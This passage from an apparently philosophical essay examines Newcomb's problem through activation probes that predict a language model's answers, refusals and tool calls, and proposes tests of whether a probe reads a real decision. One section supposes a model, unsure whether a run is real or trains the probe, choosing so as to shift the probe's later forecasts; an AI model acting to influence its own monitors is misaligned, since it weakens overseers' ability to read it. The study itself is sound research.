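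The signal may also be missing before deliberate choices. *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* reports an experiment in which people made decisions about $1,000 donations to non-profit organizations, and the readiness potential appeared before arbitrary decisions but not before deliberate ones. Someone who has thought carefully about the boxes is choosing deliberately, so Slezak's apparatus might have nothing to detect.

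Slezak was arguing for a broader claim, that Newcomb's problem has no right answer. He thinks a predictor can't rely on a brain state that comes before the decision, because a gap between the two would let the person choose differently from what the state indicated. The predictor would have to use the decision itself, and it can't act on that in advance unless an effect can come before its cause. He therefore compares the problem to Escher's endless staircase and to the liar paradox, in which a sentence denies its own truth.

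This sets too high a standard for the predictor. The demon in Slezak's own version is right 95% of the time, so one person in twenty departs from its forecast. An earlier state can therefore predict the decision well without being the decision, and there is no paradox if the agent sometimes chooses otherwise. The probes on refusals and tool calls seem to read states of this kind.

For language models, the nearest equivalent to Slezak's apparatus is a probe that reads the activations just before the model names its answer or writes a command. These probes can be extremely accurate, but by that point the model has finished reasoning, so predicting what it will write next doesn't create a Newcomb problem. To create one, the experimenter would have to take the reading while the model could still find a reason to choose differently.

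### Learning from past choices

Researchers fit a probe to a model's past choices, so a sceptic might say the probe's forecasts can only be learned correlations. The fitting does not favour a cause of the choice over a by-product that is equally easy to read. Neal's category predictor learns in much the same way, from the rates at which different groups one-box.

A probe that reads the agent's own state isn't necessarily modelling the agent, because that state can include features that play no part in the decision. Brain volume, one of the traits in Neal's example, is a property of the agent's brain, but it isn't a step in anyone's reasoning about the boxes. Similarly, activations can encode the prompt's topic or length in a way that has no effect on the answer.

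Still, how people find a measurement doesn't determine what it measures. People can calibrate a thermometer by marking where the liquid stands in melting ice and in boiling water. The marks come from past correlations, but each new reading depends on the temperature of whatever the thermometer touches. Similarly, a probe's coefficients come from old runs, but its input comes from the current one. If that input is a step in the current choice, the forecast depends on how the model is reasoning now.

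The comparison with a thermometer seems partly right, and if so, the sceptic is asking for evidence about what the probe's input is. But a thermometer keeps working because the way its liquid expands doesn't change, whereas further training can change how a model encodes its choices. So a probe may read a decision correctly in one version of a model and fail in the next.

Training on past choices also complicates FDT's advice. All the training runs used the same weights as the current run. If the model's way of thinking about the boxes had led to the opposite choice, it would presumably have done so in many of those runs too, and training would have produced a probe that made the opposite forecasts. Even a probe that responds only to the words "game show" would then depend on the decision procedure through its training data, so FDT could recommend taking one box even against a predictor that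 reads only the prompt.

How far this holds depends on whether the output for today's prompt can differ while the outputs for similar prompts stay the same. The same difficulty arises when a predictor looks up an agent's past choices. It is less serious for a language model, whose weights stay the same between runs, than for a person, whose habits of thought may change. But the model's prompts still differ between runs.

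Schwarz describes a human experiment in which the subject's past and present situations are almost identical. A person swallows a pill that stops her from forming memories for a few minutes. She can take either an opaque box alone or that box and a transparent one containing $10, and her winnings go to her favourite charity. The experimenter tells her that she faced the same choice yesterday, after taking the same pill, and that the opaque box now contains $1,000 if she took only the opaque box yesterday. Schwarz thinks many people in her position would reasonably believe the experimenter.

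He mentions that one could actually run the experiment on two successive days. The participant would then have to hear the same story on the first day, when it is false. A participant who suspects that today is the first day has a causal reason to take one box, since doing so on that day costs $10 and puts $1,000 in the next day's box. A probability of just over 1% that today is the first day is enough to make taking one box worthwhile. The reasoning resembles that of the participant who might be a simulation, except that this participant is unsure what day it is rather than who she is.

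A language model could be similarly unsure whether its answer counts for the real game or will help to train the probe. One run among several hundred would usually change the probe's coefficients very little. But with the standard payoffs, raising the chance of a full box in some later game by only 0.1 percentage points would make up for the lost $1,000. So if the model cares about later payouts, CDT might recommend taking one box, even if the finished probe will read only the prompt.

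To test whether a probe reads current reasoning, an experimenter has to remove this influence of past choices, which she can do by fixing the probe's coefficients and then changing the model's procedure.

### Conditions for reading a decision

Four kinds of evidence would each remove a different explanation for a probe's success:

| Evidence | Explanation it removes |
|---|---|
| The probe predicts better than a strong classifier that sees all the text up to the same point | It uses the wording or topic of the prompt, or what the model has already written |
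| With its coefficients fixed, the probe follows a change in the model's procedure on the same input | It uses a feature of the input that the classifier missed, or only reflects the choices in its training data |
| Changing the state it reads, by an amount that occurs naturally, changes the choice | It reads a by-product of the reasoning, or a copy that the model doesn't use |
| The choice usually stays the same after further reasoning | It reads a passing inclination |

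The comparison with a text classifier is the least decisive of these tests. A probe that reads a real decision can still only match the classifier, and a probe can beat the classifier for reasons other than reading a decision. The comparison is best used to discard weak probes before the more demanding experiments.

Testing one probe on two lightly retrained copies of a model would provide the second kind of evidence. The experiment should also include retraining that doesn't change the model's choices. If the probe's forecasts still changed, the probe would be responding to the retraining rather than the choice.

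Showing that the model uses the state doesn't show how close the model is to deciding, because an inclination or a belief about what the boxes contain can also influence a choice. To find that out, the experimenter needs to look at what happens after the reading. She could restart the model from that point many times and count how often it makes the same choice. She could also insert a good argument for the other choice and see whether the choice changes.

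The second version is harder to pass. Altering the reasoning reversed more than half of the answers that early probes predicted on the anachronism questions. The reversed answers fail this version, so it would be a mistake to call them finished decisions.

A probe can depend on the agent's decision procedure without being perfectly stable, and perfect stability would remove the conflict between the theories. If no further reasoning could change the choice, the model had already made it when the probe took its reading, and CDT recommends one box, as EDT and FDT do. To test the theories against each other, an experimenter would want a probe that met the first three conditions while the model's choice could still change. For example, 90% of continuations might keep the same choice, and a new argument might sometimes reverse it. After the reading, CDT would recommend both boxes and FDT would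 recommend one, while EDT's advice would depend on how much the model could tell about the state the probe had read.
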